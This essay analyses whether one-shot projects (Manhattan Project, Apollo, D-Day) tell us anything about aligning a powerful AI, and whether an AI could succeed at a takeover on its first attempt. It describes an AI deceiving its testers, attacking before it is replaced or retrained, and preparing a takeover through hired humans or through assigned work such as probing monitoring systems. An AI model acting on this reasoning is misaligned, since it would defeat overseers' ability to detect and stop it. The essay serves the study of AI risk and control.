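These cases suggest that a secret can survive many leaks, whereas the usual intuition is that someone always talks. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to turn that intuition into a formula. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, would need too many people to keep quiet for too long.

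He assumes that people in a conspiracy mostly want to keep it secret, but that each has the same tiny chance $p$ per year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. One leak from anyone inside ends the secret, and discovery by outsiders does not count. If $N$ people know, the chance $L$ that the secret is out after $t$ years is

$$L = 1 - e^{-t\phi}, \qquad \phi = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Grimes estimates $p$ from three scandals. Edward Snowden revealed the mass surveillance programme PRISM of the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, in 1972, about 25 years after treatment had become available. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI after about six years. Grimes assumes that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time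 it did. For PRISM he sets $N$ at 30,000, the NSA's entire staff, so

$$1-e^{-6\phi}=0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi \approx 0.116 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about four leaks a year per million people. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure, and the FBI case gives one 60 times higher. He uses the lowest of the three, which favours the conspirators.

With that value, at most about 2,500 people can know a secret that needs constant upkeep if the risk of exposure is to stay below 5% for five years. The limit is about 1,250 people for ten years and 125 for a century. The table shows how long much larger groups could keep such a secret before exposure became 95% likely.

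| Alleged secret | People who would have to know | Years until exposure is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Faked Moon landings | 411,000 | 3.7 |
| Suppressed cure for cancer | 714,000 | 3.2 |
| Climate change as a hoax, climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.8 |
| Dangers of vaccines, public health bodies only | 22,000 | 34.8 |

The two largest groups have similar lifetimes because Grimes's formula uses the probability of at least one leak in a year where it should use the expected number of leaks, $pN$. That probability cannot exceed 1, so even a billion conspirators would need three years to reach a 95% chance of a leak. With $pN$, 411,000 people would reach 95% in about 1.8 years. The correction strengthens his conclusion about large groups, but it means the exact lifetimes are unreliable.

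Readers found another mistake within days. Grimes had modelled groups that shrink as members die, and his calculated chance that the secret was already out for these groups rose for some decades and then fell. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this cannot happen, because exposure is permanent. In March Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced $t\phi$ with a sum over time, $\int_0^t \phi(t')\,dt'$, so the curves could only rise. He said, correctly, that his conclusions stood because his main results assumed groups of constant size.

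Grimes's data are a bigger weakness than his algebra. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few, that the group sizes are guesses, and that the sample omits secrets that never came out. Hagen adds that counting all NASA employees as conspirators makes no sense, since a few hundred might be enough to stage a hoax. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, notes that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst found out about the conspiracies without taking part in them. Hagen partly defends Grimes on this point, because all three worked inside the institutions concerned.

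Leaving out the secrets that were kept makes the estimate of $p$ too high, and counting an agency's whole staff makes it too low. Grimes thinks the second effect is larger, and he may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

The Manhattan Project is a rough test of Grimes's formula, which would give a 71% chance of exposure if all 130,000 workers had known the secret for three years, and 6% if only 5,000 had. Los Alamos alone had four spies. Four leaks in at most 390,000 person-years is about one per 100,000, or two and a half times Grimes's rate, and the true rate among people who knew what they were building must have been far higher.

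The bomb project leaked more than the model predicts and still succeeded. The model wrongly assumes that a single leak is fatal. Hagen points out that a conspiracy needs secrecy only until it has achieved its aim, and only from the people who could stop it. In one of Grimes's own cases, the Tuskegee study, the doctors published their results in medical journals for decades without exposure in his sense. Any physician with access to a medical library could have read about the study, but it continued until Buxtun, whose superiors had dismissed his complaints, took the story to the press.

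## What do these projects prove in the argument about AI?

Writers on AI use the history of these projects to judge whether people can make a very powerful AI safe if they get no second chance, and whether such an AI could seize power from people on its own first attempt. Proof that untried plans can work makes both outcomes more plausible. Someone who thinks that first attempts nearly always fail should expect both the developers and the AI to fail.

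### One chance to align an AI

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue goals that people can live with. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, now on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His main reason is that developers must succeed on the first critical try with an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous, because an unaligned one would kill everyone. He grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from the catastrophe itself.

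He doubts that the earlier information will be enough, because some problems appear only in an AI capable of causing them. One example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If that problem appears about as early as the average one, he reasons, around half of the others will first appear after an AI has started deceiving people. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, produce them in a realistic form and find remedies that still worked on a stronger system.

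The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but complained that Yudkowsky often infers from this that earlier experiments and failures can teach nothing, whereas Christiano expected them to teach a lot.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common. Drinking from a bottle of water is one, since the water might be poisoned and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Poison is so unlikely that this is no cause for alarm, so the number of chances matters only if failure is reasonably likely. He cites the Moon landing as a complex project that people got right the first time by practising in similar enough situations with lower stakes. He says that whether people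 can do the same with AI is a separate question.

Apollo does fit his description, though the stakes in practice were sometimes high, as the launch pad fire showed.

Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in the 2026 essay that cited the Mars Observer. He denied claiming that people can learn nothing in advance, and argued that the question is whether they learn enough. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but still lost the spacecraft. He added that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

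*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also accepts that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they have a strong theory. Both sides therefore agree that it can happen, but they disagree about how closely a trial on a weak AI resembles the case that matters.

### How close the trials came

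Several faults in the atomic project are good examples for Yudkowsky because they were absent from the smaller or safer version. Cyclotron plutonium gave no sign of the problem that ended the plutonium gun, the pilot reactor gave no sign of xenon poisoning, and the rehearsal at the Trinity site suggested that there would be little fallout. The book's supplement gives a similar example from physics. Newton's laws passed many tests but fail for objects moving near the speed of light, and before anyone could test them at such speeds, the only hints were small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

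But none of these faults ruined the atomic project, and its engineers had time to work around the first two. Christiano hopes most AI faults will be survivable in the same way.

Tests are less likely to predict the behavior of an AI than of plutonium, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI that can tell a test from a real opportunity to take over might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. One commenter in an online discussion compared this to a satellite with an external switch that selects one program for tests and another for launch. Developers could stage a fake opportunity, but *If Anyone Builds It* objects that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. Of the projects, the Normandy landings came closest to this difficulty, because rehearsals in Devon couldn't show what German defenders would do on the day.

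In the same discussion Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, argued that this difference is nearly the whole problem. Every safety measure must eventually work in a situation where nobody could test it, he said, and engineers often manage that. He finds the situation frightening when the AI is working against the testers, so he would focus on preventing that. He also doubted that much else would change at the critical moment, since machine learning systems don't normally change in many ways at once.

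Yudkowsky expects many things to change together. In his example, two dozen things are different about the first AI that could kill its makers. Twelve show early signs, and developers imagine six more and reproduce them in the laboratory. The other six come as a surprise, and a third of the remedies fail. In his view, everyone then dies.

Another commenter replied that two-thirds of the remedies ought to be plenty. They are both right about different kinds of remedy. Suppose there are five, and each has a two-thirds chance of holding, independently of the others. If safety requires all five, the chance of survival is

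$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.13$$

and if any one of them is enough, it is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.996$$

A monitor that can trigger a shutdown is the second kind, because the AI has to get past every such monitor. The weak assumption is that the safeguards fail independently. An AI trying to get past them would look for a weakness they share, and so would itself be a common cause of failure.

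### Without experiments, or with precise prediction?

The atomic bomb also came up in a short exchange on Twitter. A user called EigenGender found it noteworthy that the makers of the first nuclear weapons could not do any experiments, relied on a lot of mathematics and still succeeded on the first try. Yudkowsky replied that they succeeded because they knew what they were doing, and described their method as "analytic precise prediction of desired outcomes and of each intervening step". AI developers, he added, have nothing close to that mastery and face a much harder problem. (The exchange comes from a repost on a forum that was making fun of it, so it may lack context or later corrections.)

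EigenGender's version is wrong except about nuclear explosions, which nobody could set off before Trinity. Los Alamos tested almost everything else, including implosions.

Yudkowsky's version is too strong. The first estimate of the critical mass was far too small, and nobody predicted the trouble with reactor plutonium or the xenon at Hanford. When the physicists bet on the power of the Trinity explosion, Isidor Rabi won with a guess of 18,000 tons of TNT, reportedly because it was the only number left. Their good predictions, such as the simulations of the Christy design, came late and depended on years of measurement.

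Part of his claim still holds. The physicists understood fission well enough to know which quantities to measure and what a bad result would mean. Segrè's group could therefore rule out a weapon design by measuring how often atoms in a small sample split. AI developers who measured something equally important inside a model might not recognise its importance. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field has no theory good enough for this, and nothing in the history of the bomb suggests that experiments alone would have made up for a missing theory.

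Experts with plenty of theory have also made wrong predictions. In 1954 American designers expected about six megatons from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, and got about two and a half times as much because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The Los Alamos physicists had earlier been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, a danger Ord (2022) discusses as a potential existential risk, but Castle Bravo makes it harder to be comfortable that calculation was their only check.

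### Knowing which step is critical

Yudkowsky also thinks good engineers succeed partly by refusing hopeless projects. If someone asked an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that stopped people ageing, the engineer would say no, because nobody has a theory of what such a virus would look like. He sees building a safe superintelligence by present methods as the same kind of project.

Groves accepted more uncertainty. He committed the Army to an enormous programme when his scientists' estimate of the material needed for one bomb might have been ten times too high or too low. According to the memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success* (2025), he thought waiting for a perfect plan before taking any important step would be the surest way to fail. This was a sensible gamble because the early steps risked only money and time, and he could have cancelled the project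 years before anyone dropped a bomb if the numbers had come out badly.

Starting early is therefore safe if people know when the irreversible step will come and can still stop before it. In all three projects, people knew the hour of that step. Four men had to agree before the Trinity test could go ahead, and Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day when the forecast was bad. AI developers may not know when they are about to take such a step. Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, but he accepts that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

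Carlsmith places the critical try at the point where an AI could first take over if it chose to. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AI being unable to take over, only on it not wanting to. He thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. This would probably mean relying on other AIs, which could together take over even if none could alone. Relying on a group that could coordinate would then be a critical try of its own, and he expects this one to be harder to avoid.

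He also considers AIs that seek power separately. If their attempts are months apart, people can deal with one before the next begins, but a war or another crisis might prompt many of them to act at once. Spreading power among many AIs would help less in that case.

### The AI's own first try

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay asked whether the difficulty of one-shot projects also applies to an AI attempting a takeover. If it does, the first attempt would probably fail, and people might get a second chance at alignment.

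The takeover in Yudkowsky's 2022 list is itself an engineering project without precedent, so it is fair to compare it with these projects. In his example, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast. But several of the steps are untried, and Yudkowsky would be very sceptical of a human team that proposed the same plan.

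Yudkowsky had used the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built against Germany before the Second World War, to show that a country may get only one try at defending itself. Another commenter answered that the Germans also had only one try, and their plan worked very well. The commenter argued that having one try doesn't make a war especially hard to win, because both sides are in the same position and each only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent.

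Normandy supports this reply. The Allies made serious mistakes on the first day, especially at Omaha, but the Germans made worse ones, such as keeping an army near the Pas de Calais for weeks.

But an opponent's mistakes can only make up for some kinds of failure. At Trinity, and when the ascent engine fired on the Moon, the equipment had to work, and there was no opponent whose mistakes could make up for a failure. In a takeover that depended on a new weapon, the weapon would have to work and the AI would then have to win the struggle. If the weapon had a 20% chance of working the first time and the AI would then win half the time, the plan would succeed 10% of the time. An AI that used only existing means, such as hacking, money and persuasion, would not need a new weapon to work, so the reply about war fits that kind of takeover much better than the one with the microscopic factory.

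The commenter also doubted that people would respond to a failed takeover by making sure that nobody could attempt another. A takeover may be one-shot for the AI that tries it, which people would presumably shut down, without being one-shot for AIs in general. Suppose that every attempt has a 5% chance of success and that people learn nothing from the failures. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is

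$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If every failure led people to take precautions that halved the next attempt's chance of success, the total chance of success would stay below 10% however many attempts followed. So how reassuring it is to expect the first attempt to fail depends almost entirely on how people would respond.

### Attacks that come too early

Some people expect early failures because an AI can misjudge when it is ready. One essayist simulated a thousand hostile AIs, each guessing how many years of preparation it needed before attacking. The correct answer was ten, and the guesses averaged ten with a standard deviation of two. Most of the AIs were roughly right, but the one with the lowest guess attacked first, most often after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, the first attack most often came after about 7.5 years, and the first attacker had a decent chance of being ready only when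 there were three. The essayist argued that people would survive these premature attacks and be frightened enough to ban or tightly restrict the technology.

The simulation treats the thousand guesses as independent, which is doubtful. Copies of the same model would probably make similar mistakes. If they all made the same mistake, the thousand guesses would amount to one, as likely to be too high as too low. Yudkowsky's list also describes an AI that shows no sign of its real goals until it is almost certain to win. An AI like that would allow for errors in its own estimate, and nobody would see it fail early.

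Waiting is risky too. A rival AI might act first, or people might discover the plan. Another writer added that further training could change the AI's goals, which the AI would want to prevent. Even a careful AI might therefore attack at poor odds. For example, an AI might have a 10% chance of success now and a 60% chance in two years, but expect a 90% chance that its developers will have replaced it by then. Waiting would give it a 6% chance overall, so it would do better to attack now. This AI is perfectly rational, so early attacks remain possible even if, as one sceptic of them replied, any AI with even a 5% chance of taking over would probably be thinking quite rationally.

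A failed attack is useful only if people draw the right lesson from it. The essayist admits that a clumsy first attack might make AI look harmless. People have often needed a serious accident before acting, as NASA did with the Space Shuttle. The attackers can also learn. The Allies spent the two years after their failed attack on Dieppe applying what they had learned. If an AI's takeover attempt failed and the details became public, later AIs could study them.

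### Simulation and habit

Another argument concerns what kind of AI could carry out an untried plan. AI systems do many things well because they have practised on enormous numbers of examples. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI list that no one could make a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so an AI that managed it would have to go far beyond anything it had practised. No one would get a thousand failed tries at a drastic act such as destroying the world's AI chips either, because people would notice.

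One could conclude that such an AI would need **counterfactual simulation**, which means working out the results of an untried action by running a model of the world. If so, an AI with only learned habits would be safe in this respect, however skilled it was.

Some of the work on the atomic bomb was counterfactual simulation. Physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which they could not test by experiment, and used punched-card machines to simulate implosion.

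Yet people also got through the new parts of these projects by habit. Armstrong had never landed on the Moon before he steered past the crater, but he had practised the movements in simulators and in the flying trainer. Bales's team kept the landing going by giving a rehearsed response to an alarm whose cause nobody knew. A new operation can consist mostly of familiar pieces, so an agent that had learned only the pieces could get a long way into it. Simulation could fail as badly as habit where the pieces interacted, as the early engine shutdown on Apollo 5 showed.

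Simulation also depended on facts that no one could have worked out by thinking. Other people's measurements corrected Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass, and the tide tables for Normandy needed readings from the coast. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a critical look at claims that experts failed to foresee new technology, includes an earlier remark by Yudkowsky that three months before Fermi built the first reactor, he no longer thought nuclear energy impossible or decades away. Yudkowsky's explanation was that Fermi was by then in touch with all the work. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues against Yudkowsky that the scientists were only one component of the project and did not succeed by intelligence alone.

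This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan a takeover purely by thinking. However clever it was, it might reason soundly and still have a wrong number, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940. Yudkowsky himself notes that each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. To find the one working design among a thousand equally likely ones, even a perfect reasoner needs about ten yes-or-no results, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If nobody has already obtained those results, someone has to do the experiments, which takes time and equipment and leaves traces.

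But ten results is not many, and a less capable reasoner might need hundreds. An AI could also use other people's measurements, so it might not have to run the experiments itself. Soviet designers saved time this way by copying Fat Man. No single planner of D-Day understood the whole operation. If human projects succeeded by combining published facts, instruments and other people's skills, an AI might succeed the same way without a complete model of the world.

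If the foresight in these projects came from measurement, Christiano and Carlsmith are right to place their hopes for alignment in experiments on weaker systems, and a theory worked out in advance would probably contain mistakes like those in the first estimates of the critical mass. But the experiments must include the measurement that would reveal the problem. Los Alamos scientists trusted the plutonium gun until they tested plutonium from a reactor, which they could do safely. The equivalent for AI would be to observe a system that really could take over and knows it, which nobody can do without making the critical try.

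## Which kinds of preparation could an AI acting alone carry out?

An AI planning something untried could use the same four kinds of preparation as the planners of Trinity, Apollo and D-Day, but the difficulties would be different. Calculating and practising on copied software would take little besides computing time. An AI without helpers would struggle to get materials, sites, physical labour and other people's reactions, because these lie outside a computer.

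### Modelling and missing measurements

Modelling takes computing power and measured data. Some organisations now have abundant computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs largely by themselves) a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. An AI would still have to get its computing power from somebody, but a lack of it would rarely limit its preparations.

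Data would be harder for an AI acting alone to get, though old data can be very useful. Frisch and Peierls could have caught their mistake about the critical mass by checking a 1939 paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler that they knew. It contained the American measurement that James Chadwick remembered, which implied a likelihood of fission of about 0.4 barns, the unit physicists use for it. Frisch and Peierls had used 10, and the modern value is 1.2. Chadwick thought 0.4 was too low because the size of the nucleus suggested 1.7.

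Careful reading and good theory put the value between 0.4 and 1.7. That range was correct but too wide for designing a bomb, and narrowing it took cyclotrons and years of measurement. Mark Chadwick's history of the data shows that even then, many wartime measurements were too high because the methods had errors in the same direction. An AI reasoning from published figures might inherit such errors, and reading more papers that used the same methods would not remove them.

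Some people expect much greater intelligence to overcome such limits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thinks AI may soon speed up its own development. She expects the resulting systems to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily defeat humanity in a conflict. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her and notes that many premises of such arguments are hotly contested. One reason to agree with her is that a better reasoner would waste fewer experiments and notice clues that people overlook. Another is that many copies working quickly could get through years of human thought in a short time.

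Sceptics reply that thinking is often not the slowest part of developing a technology. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and much of that kind of work consists of building things and finding their faults. They also distrust the comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. The rules of Go are a complete model of the game, so practising was the same as playing a real game. Nobody has a model of a living cell or a new material that is both complete and quick enough to run.

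AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, replaced a great deal of laboratory work, but it learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

The disagreement comes down to whether a plan depends on a number that nobody has measured. Simulation could reveal the uneven squeeze in the early implosion design because it followed from known physics. A cleverer team might have suspected earlier that reactor plutonium would contain a second isotope, but it would probably still have needed a sample to measure how often those atoms split. Greater intelligence should therefore reduce the number of experiments a new weapon requires, perhaps by a lot, but it is hard to see how it could eliminate them. A plan that relies on existing technology may need no such measurements.

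### Rehearsal in software and with people

Software is the easiest thing for an AI to rehearse on, because a program can run in an exact copy of the environment it will face, fail, and restart a moment later without harm. But the copy must be exact. Apollo's simulators missed the radar fault behind the computer alarms because they did not reproduce one connection accurately enough, and an AI practising on its own guess at a private computer system could miss faults in the same way.

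Practice also needs a way to tell success from failure. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. For its capability update of 20 November 2026, METR tried some tasks of this sort on current models. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. These tasks concerned AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about planning a drastic act, but such a plan would also involve many decisions that nobody can score in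 advance.

An AI could practise persuading individuals, because it can have many conversations and see how each one ends. It could not practise the response of a government or an army to an emergency that had never happened before. It could ask copies of itself to play the generals and officials, but the copies would share its wrong assumptions about people. The Allied rehearsals in Devon for the Normandy landings had a similar limit, because they could not show how the German defenders would react.

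The Allies partly made up for this by reading German radio traffic, from which they learned how the Germans were reacting to their deceptions in time to adjust them. An AI that could watch people respond and change its plan would likewise depend less on rehearsal, as long as it could reverse its early steps.

### Test articles and the laboratory

A test article needs materials, space and someone to handle it. An AI without a body would have to work through people or machines, so the relevant evidence is how well AI systems guide people through physical work.

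Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public experiment, a randomised trial, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

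Five tasks together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a common laboratory virus, and measuring RNA. The main question was how many people would complete the middle three.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
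| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Completed the core tasks, as the researchers had assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure, but it grew cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of those models on novices. It is only weak evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

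The reasons the AI group struggled matter more here than the averages. On the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices could not tell. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

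An AI directing the work, rather than waiting for questions, could demand a photograph at every step and would presumably look for skilled people, who can spot a bad instruction. Hong and colleagues mention other studies in which AI systems have helped trained researchers work faster. But the trial also made several things easier than they would be for an AI acting alone. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, paid the participants, and split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to join into one process. In this report's terms, the trial was a set of component tests, and an end-to-end test would have been harder.

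The trial used models that are now old. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got GPT-5 only in August 2025, near the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current systems could do. They point to Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology, which makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory procedures. Such errors held back the DNA task, so a repeat of the trial with today's models could have a quite different result, though better advice would not improve unpractised participants' manual skill.

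Experts and experienced forecasters outside the research team predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The first forecast was several times the actual rate, and the second was nearly double. They also expected growing cells to be difficult, but most people managed it. An AI planning around human helpers would have to make similar forecasts about people it had never seen work.

### Copies as backups

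An AI's clearest advantage over Groves is that it needs only more computing to run a second copy of itself, whereas he had to pay for a second uranium plant. The second copy protects against a broken machine, and against slips that one copy makes and the other happens to avoid.

Voting among copies does not protect against mistakes that all the copies learned in training. If a model misunderstands how a piece of equipment works, so does every copy, and the misunderstanding becomes a common-cause failure. Suppose each copy gets a certain kind of decision wrong 20% of the time, and five copies vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If half of each copy's mistakes are ones that all the copies make together, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time, and adding copies cannot bring this below 10%. Shared causes limit the benefit of spare parts in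 the same way.

The share of a model's errors that its copies also make surely varies from task to task and has to be measured. Giving copies different instructions, or having them solve a problem by different methods, should reduce this overlap. So should using models from different companies, much as NASA gave the lunar module two guidance systems with different software. But the companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share some mistakes. An AI that used another company's model would also have to get that model to cooperate, and would no longer be acting alone.

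The best check on a shared mistake is a measurement, because the world did not learn from the same text.

Copies that share faults are also easier to stop, because a method that blocks or detects one copy will probably work on the rest.

### How long a task can AI systems finish?

METR's best-known measure of reliability is the **time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

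The 50% horizon has grown very fast. In January, METR (2026) put it at a little over five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, before a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In January it had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It concludes that progress continues and is getting harder to measure.

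Two recent reanalyses support the trend in METR's time horizons more than the individual values. METR treats the time people took on each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post that relies on code that an AI mostly wrote, allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon might really be 7 or 37 hours.

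In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the length of task AIs could do from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

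The tasks that AI agents can finish alone are much shorter in ordinary work than in METR's tests. OpenAI estimated that, between March and October 2026, the share of its own researchers' tasks that its agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam compared figures like these with METR's in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

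| Tasks | Success rate | Length in human time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | 16 hours or more |
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | About 4 hours (Naam's reading of the chart) |
| OpenAI's research work | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's research work | 80% | About 16 minutes (Naam's adjusted estimate) |
| Google's internal work | 80% | About 9 minutes |

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, so it is partly his own judgement. The rows also cover different models and months. METR's task lengths reflect how long skilled people take when they are new to the problem. An expert might finish up to ten times faster, which accounts for part of the gap. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of somebody's real job.

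### From half the time to the one time

A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that a model fails about half of the tasks of that length. Failure has no consequences in METR's tests, but a single failure can ruin a one-shot project. If such a project had ten necessary steps, and the model had a 50% chance of completing each, all ten would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

The tests also cannot show the reliability that a careful planner would want. If a model completed all 31 of METR's long tasks from January, the method that gave 37% for three successes out of three would rule out only success rates below about 91%. Ruling out rates below 99% would take about 300 tasks without a failure, and a single badly written task could spoil the result.

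Error recovery changes this calculation more than anything else. Suppose a model gets a step right half the time, checks each attempt, and tries again whenever it finds a mistake. If the check never rejects good work and catches 90% of bad work, the step ends up right about 91% of the time:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

Ten steps like that would all succeed about 39% of the time, up from 0.1%. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, each step succeeds 67% of the time, and all ten succeed about 2% of the time. So once a model can retry, its ability to detect its own mistakes matters more than its success rate on one attempt. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's experience, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

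The calculation assumes that a model that fails a task is as likely to succeed on its second attempt as on its first. A model might instead complete half of the tasks every time and never complete the others, in which case trying again gains nothing. METR's horizons already include some recovery, because the agents in its tests can run their programs and fix what breaks, so counting recovery again would exaggerate their abilities.

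An AI could retry everything before the irreversible step, as Robert could repeat his measurement at the end of the ramp, but it would have only one attempt at the step itself and could not recover from a failure there. It might still take that step despite poor odds if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

### Help from people and from assigned work

This section assumes an AI acting alone, but it might get help from people. It might hire them to do harmless-looking parts of a job without telling them its purpose, much as most of the people who built the Trinity site did not know what it was for. People who shared its aims might also help it knowingly. Either way, it would gain the hands, materials and practical skill it lacks by itself, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the skill of those people would matter a great deal.

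An AI might not even have to hire anyone, because its assigned work could include the experiments it needs. AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this speeds up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as research assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

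A model in that position is allowed to use real computing power and data, and to see real results. If its task is to find weaknesses in computer systems, or to work out how a monitoring system can fail, the assignment may provide the component test that a hostile plan would need. Agents are currently better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but 35% of the time at launching that training and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

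Assigned work is also limited because somebody else chooses the questions. Sound experiments on cyclotron plutonium at Los Alamos could not answer the question that mattered for the bomb. An AI that depended on its employer's experiments would often find that they left out a measurement it needed. It would then have to ask for that measurement or make it without permission. If it hired people, they would see at least their own part of the work, though they might not understand it.

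## Would an AI's preparations be noticed?

An AI that prepared entirely within its assigned work would buy nothing and hire nobody, so only the people running the computers it used could notice. They would still have to complete the same four steps as with the Manhattan Project, from observing a trace of the preparations to acting on it in time.

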